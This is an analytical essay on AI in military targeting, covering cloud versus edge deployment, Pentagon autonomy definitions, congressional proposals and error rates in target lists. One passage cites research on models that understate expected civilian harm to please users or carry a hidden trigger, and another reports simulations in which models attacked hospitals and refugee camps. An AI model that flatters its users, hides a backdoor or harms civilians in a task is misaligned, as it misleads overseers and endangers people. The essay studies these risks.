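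OpenAI's published answer to Anthropic, the sentence about edge deployment, is a good one for a weapon that has to find its own targets in an area without communications. It doesn't cover a group of machines in which a remote model selects the target and another model completes the attack. In that case, OpenAI would have to rely on its other protections, the contract clause on directing weapons and its own monitoring, because the model's location would not have prevented the use.

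Anthropic's own conduct complicates its argument. During the same weeks, it offered to have Claude coordinate a fleet of drones that could eventually be lethal, a larger role than the one OpenAI reportedly took. According to a person who spoke to Bloomberg, the company thought its proposal stayed within its red line because Claude would not make targeting or weapons decisions, and because a human could monitor the system and stop it. This reasoning is consistent with rejecting the cloud-only compromise, since it relied on what the model did and who supervised it, and where the model ran made little difference to either. But a human can stop the drones only while the link to them works, so Anthropic's safeguard was also vulnerable to jamming.

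### What counts as the cloud

There are several options between running a model in a distant data centre and running it on a drone's own computer. OpenAI's published terms set no minimum distance between a data centre and the fighting, and much of the contract remains redacted.

An air-gapped server has no connection to the public internet, but a model running on one still counts as deployed in the cloud. US intelligence agencies began a partnership with Amazon in 2013 that led to its cloud handling classified material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and OpenAI's agreement is also for classified networks. The air gap protects secrets, but it doesn't necessarily separate the model from weapons. If the headquarters that controls the drones is on the same closed network, the model can send it a list of targets or a set of routes without using the internet.

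A military data centre near the front is harder to classify. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that delay gives militaries a reason to move computing closer to where they need it. But distance accounts for little of the delay. A signal can travel through 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back in about a tenth of a second, so moving the servers would do little to shorten a 10-second wait if most of it came from the model or a crowded radio channel. The larger benefit is that nearby drones could still reach the servers by local radio after an enemy had cut the long-distance links. This would still be cloud deployment, but the chance of a severed connection would be much less reassuring.

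The US Army is already extending its digital networks into this middle ground. In October 2026 it gave the defence company Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion (McMiler, 2026, *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*). The Army had tried out the data layer of Anduril's Lattice software in divisions, and the contract introduces it at the level of the corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions. Anduril also markets a version of Lattice that lets one operator coordinate different kinds of robots. The contract shows that the Army is investing in the connections between headquarters and units in the field, though not that any chatbot directs weapons through Lattice. A remote model would need such connections to take part in their operations.

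Portable hardware makes it hardest to say what counts as the cloud. Cloud companies sell servers in shipping containers and rugged cases that run much the same software as their large data centres and can operate without an outside connection. If soldiers put one of these cases in a truck and reached the model over a local network, a supplier could call it a small data centre, while a critic could call it a device in the field. Both descriptions would be accurate, and a promise of cloud-only deployment would not settle which one applied.

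A more useful test is whether the model keeps working for the troops after its supplier loses contact with it. If it does, neither a cut link nor the supplier can be relied on to stop it, and those two safeguards are the main reasons for preferring the cloud. By this test, a disconnected server in a truck is much closer to edge deployment than to an ordinary data centre. The same server on the "brain" drone of a swarm would clearly be on an edge device, even if that drone carried no explosives, so OpenAI's statement that it isn't putting its models on edge devices should rule that out.

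Since August 2025, OpenAI has also released some less powerful models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A contract that keeps its other models in the cloud can't physically prevent these from running on a drone.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

An enemy can try to cut off a remote model by attacking the data centre it runs in. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes started fires and knocked out power, and the failures spread to banks, payment systems, transport and food-delivery apps. According to Buzatu, the strikes came amid claims that commercial clouds might be supporting AI-assisted targeting.

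The attacks suggest that combatants have begun to treat the cloud as part of the fighting force, but Buzatu found nothing on the public record that establishes these data centres were doing military work. Under the law of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify beforehand that a site is being used for military work, and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. This is especially hard with a cloud, because its operator can move work between locations and outsiders can't see what a given building is processing. Buzatu therefore recommends that states separate military from civilian computing as far as they can, and cites South Korea's dedicated defence data centre as a model.

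The possibility of such attacks partly supports OpenAI's argument, because a weapon that needs a data centre has one more way to fail. But an operator that can move its work elsewhere may be able to keep the model running after losing a building. The threat gives militaries another reason to spread their computing across smaller sites, some of them closer to the troops, where the difference between cloud and edge is least clear.

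The first premise therefore holds for a weapon that must find and choose its own targets after losing contact, or correct its aim at a moving vehicle in the last seconds. OpenAI's cloud-only models can't do either. They could still choose the vehicle several minutes earlier and send its description to a drone running someone else's software. Cloud-only deployment means such an attack needs a connection when the target is chosen, but it doesn't require a person to choose the target. Whether the combination would legally be an autonomous weapon depends on whether the definition covers only the drone or the whole network that selects and attacks the target.

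## Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines what counts as an autonomous weapon for US forces. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The Pentagon considers a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, as long as they can attack without further input. Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack.

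A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, choose when to fire and steer the weapon in its last seconds, as long as the operator still decides which targets to attack.

The operator can select a group of targets, but it has to be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not just a model of tank. An officer who sends a drone to destroy the four tanks on a certain road has selected the targets. If the officer instead sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone selects the targets.

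Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate" in the directive or require a person to approve each attack. Before development begins, officials check that people can exercise judgment at some point in the planning and use of the weapon. A commander might do this hours before an attack by setting the area and time limit.

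The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without further human action once activated, if they pass its checks. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. One told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

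This also affects OpenAI's contract, whose clause on autonomous weapons depends on a requirement for "human control", while the directive requires room for human judgment. OpenAI could argue that the two mean the same thing. The Pentagon could reply that a commander who set the limits of a mission in the morning had exercised all the judgment its policy requires, and that the clause therefore doesn't prohibit anything later that day.

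### Who reviews what

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (now Emil Michael), and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve formal development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

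Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are some autonomous ones, chiefly those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target only objects. Michael's example of a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep would probably be exempt if an operator supervised it.

In the 2023 revision, officials expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but they imposed no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, stressed that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

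Software that only recommends targets usually doesn't need the senior review. If a manufacturer builds it into a weapon, such as a drone that highlights possible targets on the pilot's screen, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review, but the rules on testing, training and clear displays still apply. If the software is separate from any weapon, none of the directive applies, because the Pentagon excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Oddly, the directive therefore requires more testing of software that highlights a truck for a drone pilot than of a cloud model that put the truck on the target list.

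Brianna Rosen, the Oxford researcher who pointed out this gap soon after the OpenAI deal, has since examined it in more detail with Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that the exclusion rests on a flawed presumption that software preserves human judgment if it shapes the use of force without carrying it out. They describe faults that testing might catch. A model might understate the expected harm to civilians because its users would prefer a low figure, or an enemy might tamper with it so that it behaved normally until a trigger appeared. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say these faults could plausibly occur in military use, but not that they have.

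Decision support is still subject to rules. Lawyers help validate targets, and the law of war applies whatever software the staff use. The Pentagon has also had ethical principles for AI since 2020, under which its systems should be traceable and reliable. But in October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including some for recognising targets, do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

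### Whether the law on new weapons applies

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is broader than the Pentagon's directive. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons, including semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from the senior review.

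The protocol does not define "means or method of warfare", so whether the term covers a model that only recommends targets is unsettled. Such a model can change who gets attacked, which is one reason to include it. If it confused fertiliser stores with missile stores, lawyers who reviewed only the missile would not discover the error. But maps, radios and intelligence databases also influence who gets attacked, and few people would want to review all of those as weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal reviews of decision-support systems mandatory and to treat the software as a "means or method of warfare", which suggests that the Pentagon does not already do so routinely.

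Even with a mandatory review, staff would have to validate each target. The review takes place before a military adopts a system and concerns the system's expected use in general. Lawyers could examine the model's error rate, the age of its data and how it reports uncertainty, but they couldn't establish in advance that a particular warehouse would be a lawful target.

A cloud model is also awkward to review because its supplier may keep updating it. The Pentagon's directive requires a new review of an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval if changes to its algorithms make it substantially different from what officials approved. The directive has no equivalent rule for a separate model that recommends targets.

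### One wrong building, three systems

Suppose a model wrongly concludes that a fertiliser warehouse holds ballistic missiles. That mistake could lead to a strike in any of three different systems.

In system A, an officer sends an armed drone to patrol the district and destroy any missile stores it finds. An onboard model picks out the warehouse, and the drone attacks it. This is an autonomous weapon because the officer chose only a class of target and the drone selected the building. It needs the senior review because it isn't defending against a sudden attack.

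In system B, a model in a data centre searches satellite images and intelligence reports, classifies the warehouse as a missile store, and sends its coordinates to a launcher, which fires automatically. Someone switched the system on that morning, but nobody has done anything since.

System C uses the same model and missile, but the coordinates appear on a screen. The launcher doesn't fire until an officer presses a button to approve the strike, which takes the officer four seconds.

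System B is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as the weapon system. If it is only the missile, the weapon isn't autonomous, because the missile flies to a point and doesn't select a target. But it isn't semi-autonomous either, because that category covers only attacks on targets that an operator has selected. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", and that definition includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs to function. On that reading, the model, the link, the launcher and the missile are a single system. It selects and engages a target without further human action, so it is as autonomous as system A.

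Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande support this reading of the text in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They point out that the Pentagon's definition is "functional, not physical", since it depends on the human's role and not on what the system is made of. In practice, they say, people still apply it to the drone or the missile and overlook the software in command. They want the Pentagon to name that software explicitly. Unlike most people who favour a wider definition, they also want the United States to adopt autonomous weapons faster.

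In system C, an officer approves the model's choice before the attack, so formally the officer selected the target. The weapon is therefore semi-autonomous at most, and the model may fall outside the directive. The definitions don't set a minimum time for approval or require the officer to see any evidence, so approving a target in four seconds still counts as selecting it.

A small software change would alter how system C is classified. If the missile launched unless the officer objected within four seconds, the system would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need the senior review, even though the officer would have the same screen, information and time.

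The last two rows of the table swap the locations of the models in systems A and C.

| System | Where the model runs | Human action after activation | Category under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the drone | None | Autonomous | Yes |
| B | Data centre | None | Autonomous, if the model counts as part of the weapon system | Yes, on that reading |
| C | Data centre | An officer approves the strike | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive | No |
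| A, with the model moved | Data centre, using the drone's video | None | Autonomous, on the same reading as B | Yes, on that reading |
| C, with the model moved | On the drone | An officer approves the strike | Semi-autonomous | No |

Whether a system is an autonomous weapon still depends on whether a person selects the target after activation, though moving the model can start an argument about where the weapon system ends. The second premise, that a model kept outside the weapon only advises, is therefore true of system C and false of system B, although both use the same model in the same data centre. When Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, said that Claude had no connection to "effectors", she was describing how the military had set up its software at the time. The military could connect a cloud model to a launcher without moving the model.

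OpenAI's cloud-only terms would therefore keep its models out of system A as first described, but not out of B or C.

### "Supporting" and "controlling" the kill chain

Retired commanders tend to draw the line between systems B and C. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, wants AI to help select targets. In his experience, the military collected far more information than its analysts could process and left much of it unexamined.

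Votel's point is a good reason not to treat all targeting software as a menace. If the unread information included a report that the warehouse had switched to fertiliser, a model that found it could save lives. Supporters also argue that such software can reduce human error and limit harm to civilians. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) set out these claims in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, then question them.

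Deptula's distinction is less useful within system C. An officer who checks the images and rejects one proposal in five is receiving support. If the officer approves every proposal without reading it, the model is effectively in control, yet the directive puts both cases in the same category. Deptula's own test is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment", but the Pentagon left "appropriate" undefined.

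Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, compared autonomous weapons with land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe and are hard to recall. The directive excludes mines, among other weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Trump did not specify whether the update should cover decision support, though the memorandum's phrase "AI systems that respect the chain of command" could include it.

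A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six sets of questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He thus treated recommendations, like weapons, as a possible cause of friendly fire.

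Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable where unreliability endangers the military's own troops, but it is less reassuring in system B or C, where a reliable missile would still hit the fertiliser store at the location the model supplied. Horowitz also thinks Congress could make a difference by writing into law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

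Others disagree about how much of the directive needs changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. That would cover system B but not system C, where an officer still has to approve the strike.

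Rosen and Anderson-Samways would regulate system C directly. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each attack that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force, and to keep readable records of how the system reached its output. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. That review would take up much of the time the software saves, and a commander facing missile launchers that move every twenty minutes would resist it. A rule for software that names or ranks individual targets would be easier to defend than one for everything a targeting staff uses, and it would still cover the model that misidentified the warehouse.

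### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress had a chance to settle some of this in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted wording on autonomous weapons that came mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

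The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its target selection. Congress would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. AI could not take part in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

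The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. It also gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

If a strike hit the wrong warehouse, the most useful of these requirements would be to keep records of the logic behind target selection. Investigators could see which images and reports the model had relied on, and whether it had flagged any uncertainty. The requirements for supervision and intervention would do less to constrain system C, because it already meets them on paper by giving an officer a button and four seconds to use it.

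Another provision would apply more directly to decision support. NOTUS reports that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning an attack includes nominating and ranking targets, so this could apply to a model that is never connected to a weapon. But the senators did not specify what the judgment would consist of.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares bills in which several senators proposed more precise tests. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used for force make errors no more often than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's would require testing to include a realistic civilian presence. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review, which might have saved the warehouse if the model's output had been uncertain,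 but not if it had been wrong with high confidence.

According to Just Security, Mark Kelly's bill came closest to defining human control because it would require commanders and operators to understand the context in which a weapon works. Parts of it went into the committee's draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as keeping human authority over lethal force. None of the bills fully defined meaningful human control, the standard that a person's role in an attack be substantial and not merely formal. Just Security doubts that an operator can meet that standard by approving only a system's final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it.

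After the committee finished, the full Senate still had to pass the bill and agree on a common text with the House. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging lawmakers to add "robust guardrails" on military AI to the bill (Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The provisions were then still only a committee proposal, and such proposals often change before a defence bill passes.

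### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The convention's expert group had until 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement, before a review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Delegates met the week after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

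In its 2025 working draft, the group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as essentially an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. This definition fits system B better than the Pentagon's does because it explicitly covers weapons made of several connected parts. System C and other software that only recommends targets would fall outside it. Any text from the November conference may differ from this draft.

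Diplomats have discussed decision support mainly in a separate UN process on military AI in general, which held exchanges in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for those exchanges, warned that decision-support systems can erode the judgment needed to comply with the law because they replace "qualitative judgments" with statistical inference. A model can estimate how many people are inside a warehouse, but someone still has to judge whether striking it would be proportionate.

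## What is settled when software nominates and ranks targets

A commander usually judges whether a strike would be proportionate late in the process, after someone else has chosen which places to consider. If software makes that choice, the commander receives a ranked list that the software has cut down from thousands of objects. The third premise, that a person who receives advice still decides, is true in the sense that the commander can refuse any target on the list. But the commander is unlikely to hear about places the software left out and may never get to the targets near the bottom. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

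### From raw data to a ranked list

Militaries keep the details of their systems secret, but the basic operations are well known. The first is detection. Engineers train a vision model on labelled pictures, and it scores each object in a new picture for how closely it resembles, say, a missile store. Similar models can process radar and thermal data, phone calls, emails and social media posts, according to Wood and colleagues. A model may do badly if the place it searches looks different from the places in its training pictures. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in images of Houston, which might fail in Russia or Germany.

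Data fusion joins records that seem to be about the same place. One record might be a satellite image of a warehouse on the edge of town, and another an intercepted call about "the depot by the river". The software has to work out whether the depot is the warehouse. If it wrongly matches them, it attaches evidence about another building to the warehouse.

The software then combines the evidence into a single score and nominates anything above a chosen threshold. Users may be able to write such rules themselves. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir claims its MetaConstellation platform sends automatic alerts when user-set conditions are met. For example, an analyst could ask for an alert whenever long trucks visit a guarded building at night. Finally, the software ranks the nominations by score, or by a formula that also includes military value and urgency.

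A language model can extract names, places and dates from written reports at the start of this process. At the end, it can summarise each entry, give reasons for its rank and draft the target folder.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways invent a scenario in which the staff see a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already in the area. The software offers one, warns that the available weapon has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the lawyer then have a real choice between letting the target escape and putting more civilians at risk, but they still depend on the software for the estimate and for which options they see.

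### A search through 100,000 objects

Suppose a region contains 100,000 buildings and vehicles, and 1,000 of them are real targets. The software finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. (All these numbers are invented.) The result is:

- 90% of 1,000 real targets = 900 true nominations
- 1% of 99,000 other objects = 990 false nominations

Only 900 of the 1,890 entries on the list, or about 48 per cent, are correct, and another 100 real targets are missing from it. Yet the software has classified 98,910 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so its manufacturer could truthfully call it 98.9 per cent accurate. The list is much worse than that figure suggests because harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 1 per cent of them adds 990 buildings to the list.

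The list becomes less accurate as real targets become rarer. If there were only 100 real targets among the same 99,000 harmless objects, the software would find 90 of them and still flag 990 of the harmless objects, so one nomination in twelve would be correct. The list can therefore get worse during a war as forces destroy the real targets, even if the software works as well as it did on the first day. Staff can slow this decline by recording which nominations turned out to be false.

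Moving the threshold changes the list too. The table assumes that the scores of real targets and of other objects follow two slightly overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Real targets found | False nominations | Length of list | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 975 | 4,950 | 5,925 | 16% |
| Middle | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% |
| High | 700 | 99 | 799 | 88% |

No threshold is right for every situation. A commander whose own cities are under missile attack may have good reason to choose the low threshold and find 275 more targets than with the high one. But that choice multiplies the false nominations by 50, and it is only defensible if people have time to check the nominations. An officer reviewing the warehouse can't tell from its file whether a stricter threshold would have excluded it, unless the screen also shows its score and the threshold.

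Data fusion can greatly improve these figures. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates checks all 1,890 nominations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm 810 real targets and only about 10 false ones, making the list almost 99 per cent correct. But the two sensors may well make the same mistakes. If the fertiliser warehouse has long trucks, a fence and guards, it may look like a missile store from both a satellite and a drone. The second sensor would then confirm many of the first one's errors, and the staff would have more confidence in them.

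### What the ranking decides

Suppose on another day the list has 1,000 nominations and the available forces can strike 100. Staff start at the top and approve four out of every five, so they have their 100 targets after reviewing 125 nominations, and nobody looks at the other 875.

A good ranking puts most false nominations near the bottom, so the places that people review are more reliable than the list as a whole. But if the software consistently gives fertiliser stores high scores, those false nominations will be concentrated at the top, where the strikes are.

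The order also depends on the ranking formula. Suppose the software gives the warehouse a 50 per cent chance of being a missile store and a military value of 10, and gives a radar site a 90 per cent chance of being genuine and a value of 4. Ranking by probability alone puts the radar first, but ranking by probability multiplied by value puts the warehouse first, because it scores 5 and the radar scores 3.6. The second formula is a reasonable way to pursue important targets, but it moves doubtful ones up the list.

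Now suppose the designers subtract a fifth of a point for each civilian death the software predicts. If it predicts ten deaths at the warehouse and none at the radar, the warehouse drops to 3 points and the radar ranks first again. The designers have partly settled how to weigh civilian lives against military gain, perhaps months earlier and without any particular building in mind. The Joint Chiefs' manual rules out deciding a strike purely by numbers. This formula wouldn't decide one, but it would affect whether a lawyer ever saw the warehouse file.

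Human staffs also make ranking mistakes, but others in the meeting can challenge an officer who ranks the warehouse too high. A mistake in a formula affects every similar building on the list.

### How errors pass between models

Using several models in a chain can compound their errors. If three models are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. Errors may also become harder to spot as they pass from one model to the next. One model might read a report of "possible missile parts, unconfirmed" and label the warehouse "missile-related", leaving out that the report was unconfirmed. The next might list the warehouse as a missile store, and a third might recommend a weapon for striking it.

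Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in financial reports. They built a chain of four AI agents: a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a writer that turned these into prose, and a reviewer that checked the text for consistency but couldn't see the filings. They planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for suspicious claims, also without seeing the filings. It detected 72 per cent of the errors at that stage, but only 51 per cent in the final report.

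Checking earlier helped far more than checking only at the end. In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar used a simple program to compare the numbers with known correct values. When it checked only the final report, 58 per cent of the errors remained, against 61 per cent with no check at all. When it checked the output at every handoff and passed on corrections, 16 per cent remained. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the final check came too late for any agent to correct the report. The program also had the correct values to check against, which a targeting staff lacks.

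These were small, older models tested on a civilian task, so the percentages won't carry over to targeting. But another non-military experiment had similar results. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that chains of models without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model, while structured handoffs reliably improved accuracy.

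A target can also be wrong because the information is old. Suppose a list of missile stores is perfect on the day staff compile it, and the enemy then empties 2 per cent of the remaining stores each day. After 30 days, only about 55 per cent of the entries will still be correct. Better analysis of the old satellite images won't help, since they were accurate when taken. Processing can also hide the information's age. If a language model drafts a target folder this morning from a summary that omits the image's date, the folder will look new. And if three reports repeat one old sighting, fusion software may count them as three sources.

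The US military is starting to link such tools. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that testing the parts separately can't show that such a system is reliable as a whole. Some behaviour appears only when the agents work together, and outputs that are valid on their own may conflict. An agent that remembers earlier work may also behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as what a system does within a tightly limited mission.

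### Why a good explanation proves little

A language model that explains a nomination normally works from the records it receives. If those records wrongly describe a fertiliser store as a missile store, the model can write as clear a case for striking the site as it would for a real missile store.

The earlier example shows how little a persuasive summary may help an officer tell real targets from false ones. Suppose the model writes a persuasive summary for 95 per cent of the 900 true nominations and 90 per cent of the 990 false ones. An officer who reads all 1,890 summaries and keeps only the persuasive cases will have 855 real targets and 891 false ones. The share of correct entries rises from 48 to 49 per cent.

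Singh and Pawar found that better-written reports could be less accurate. Reports checked at every handoff scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, while those checked only at the end scored 4.44, although they contained far more of the planted errors. The reports checked at every handoff lost marks mainly because the program had removed false numbers and the next agent had failed to insert the right ones. Some of the gap may be chance, since the reports checked only at the end also scored higher than reports with no check (4.16), even though the final check couldn't change them.

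An explanation is more useful when the officer can check it. An officer who reads "Two long trucks entered on 3 March, according to this image" can look at the image and may notice that 3 March was five weeks ago. There is nothing to check in an explanation such as "The pattern of activity is consistent with missile storage."

### The US Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has compared people and AI tools in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH. The second, in the summer of 2025, tested how well software could match an aircraft and weapon to a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. But not all ten were workable. For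 example, he said, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favourable account. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true if the human teams also proposed some plans that wouldn't work. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of one company's solutions would need more than 50 hours to read them, so in practice software would have to choose which ones the officer saw.

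In the third experiment, in September 2025, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan responses to problems such as an airstrike or a damaged air base. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them produced plans that were 97 per cent viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up).

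That comparison overstates the software's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers had deliberately put the people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand so that its software could use it. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans was one of 13 steps towards an order that forces could carry out.

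Even so, the gap is large. Part of the explanation is that some participants forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund told Breaking Defense. That would apply in a real war, when people are also tired and overloaded.

In May 2026, the Air Force tested a chain of tools from different companies. One identified and categorised objects, another matched them with available forces, and a third generated plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a participant, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way. An official article on a later trial, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, also emphasises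 speed and gives no accuracy figures.

The trials are good evidence that software can plan quickly and, with well-prepared data, plan well. They provide much less evidence about how well it nominates targets. A plan to bomb the fertiliser warehouse could be viable, with the right aircraft, enough fuel and a suitable weapon, even if the warehouse should not have been nominated.

### Tests on the law of war

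Researchers outside the military have tested whether language models follow the law of war. The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam such as *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which put 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The right answer is the proportionality rule and a duty to take feasible precautions. Because the question states the expected civilian deaths, a model can answer it correctly and still be unable to tell how many civilians are in a building.

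Models may also break rules they have learned. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts, 30 with each of three models. In each, one model played six countries over 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five military targets, five dual-use targets (those with both military and civilian uses), and five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third, and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The expected civilian harm per strike on civilian and dual-use targets also rose as the conflicts went on.

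Those models are now old, and they were playing governments at war rather than advising an officer. The menu also included illegal attacks, which a real targeting system could leave out. But the models chose targets with labels such as "civilian hospital", so mistaken identity doesn't explain their choices.

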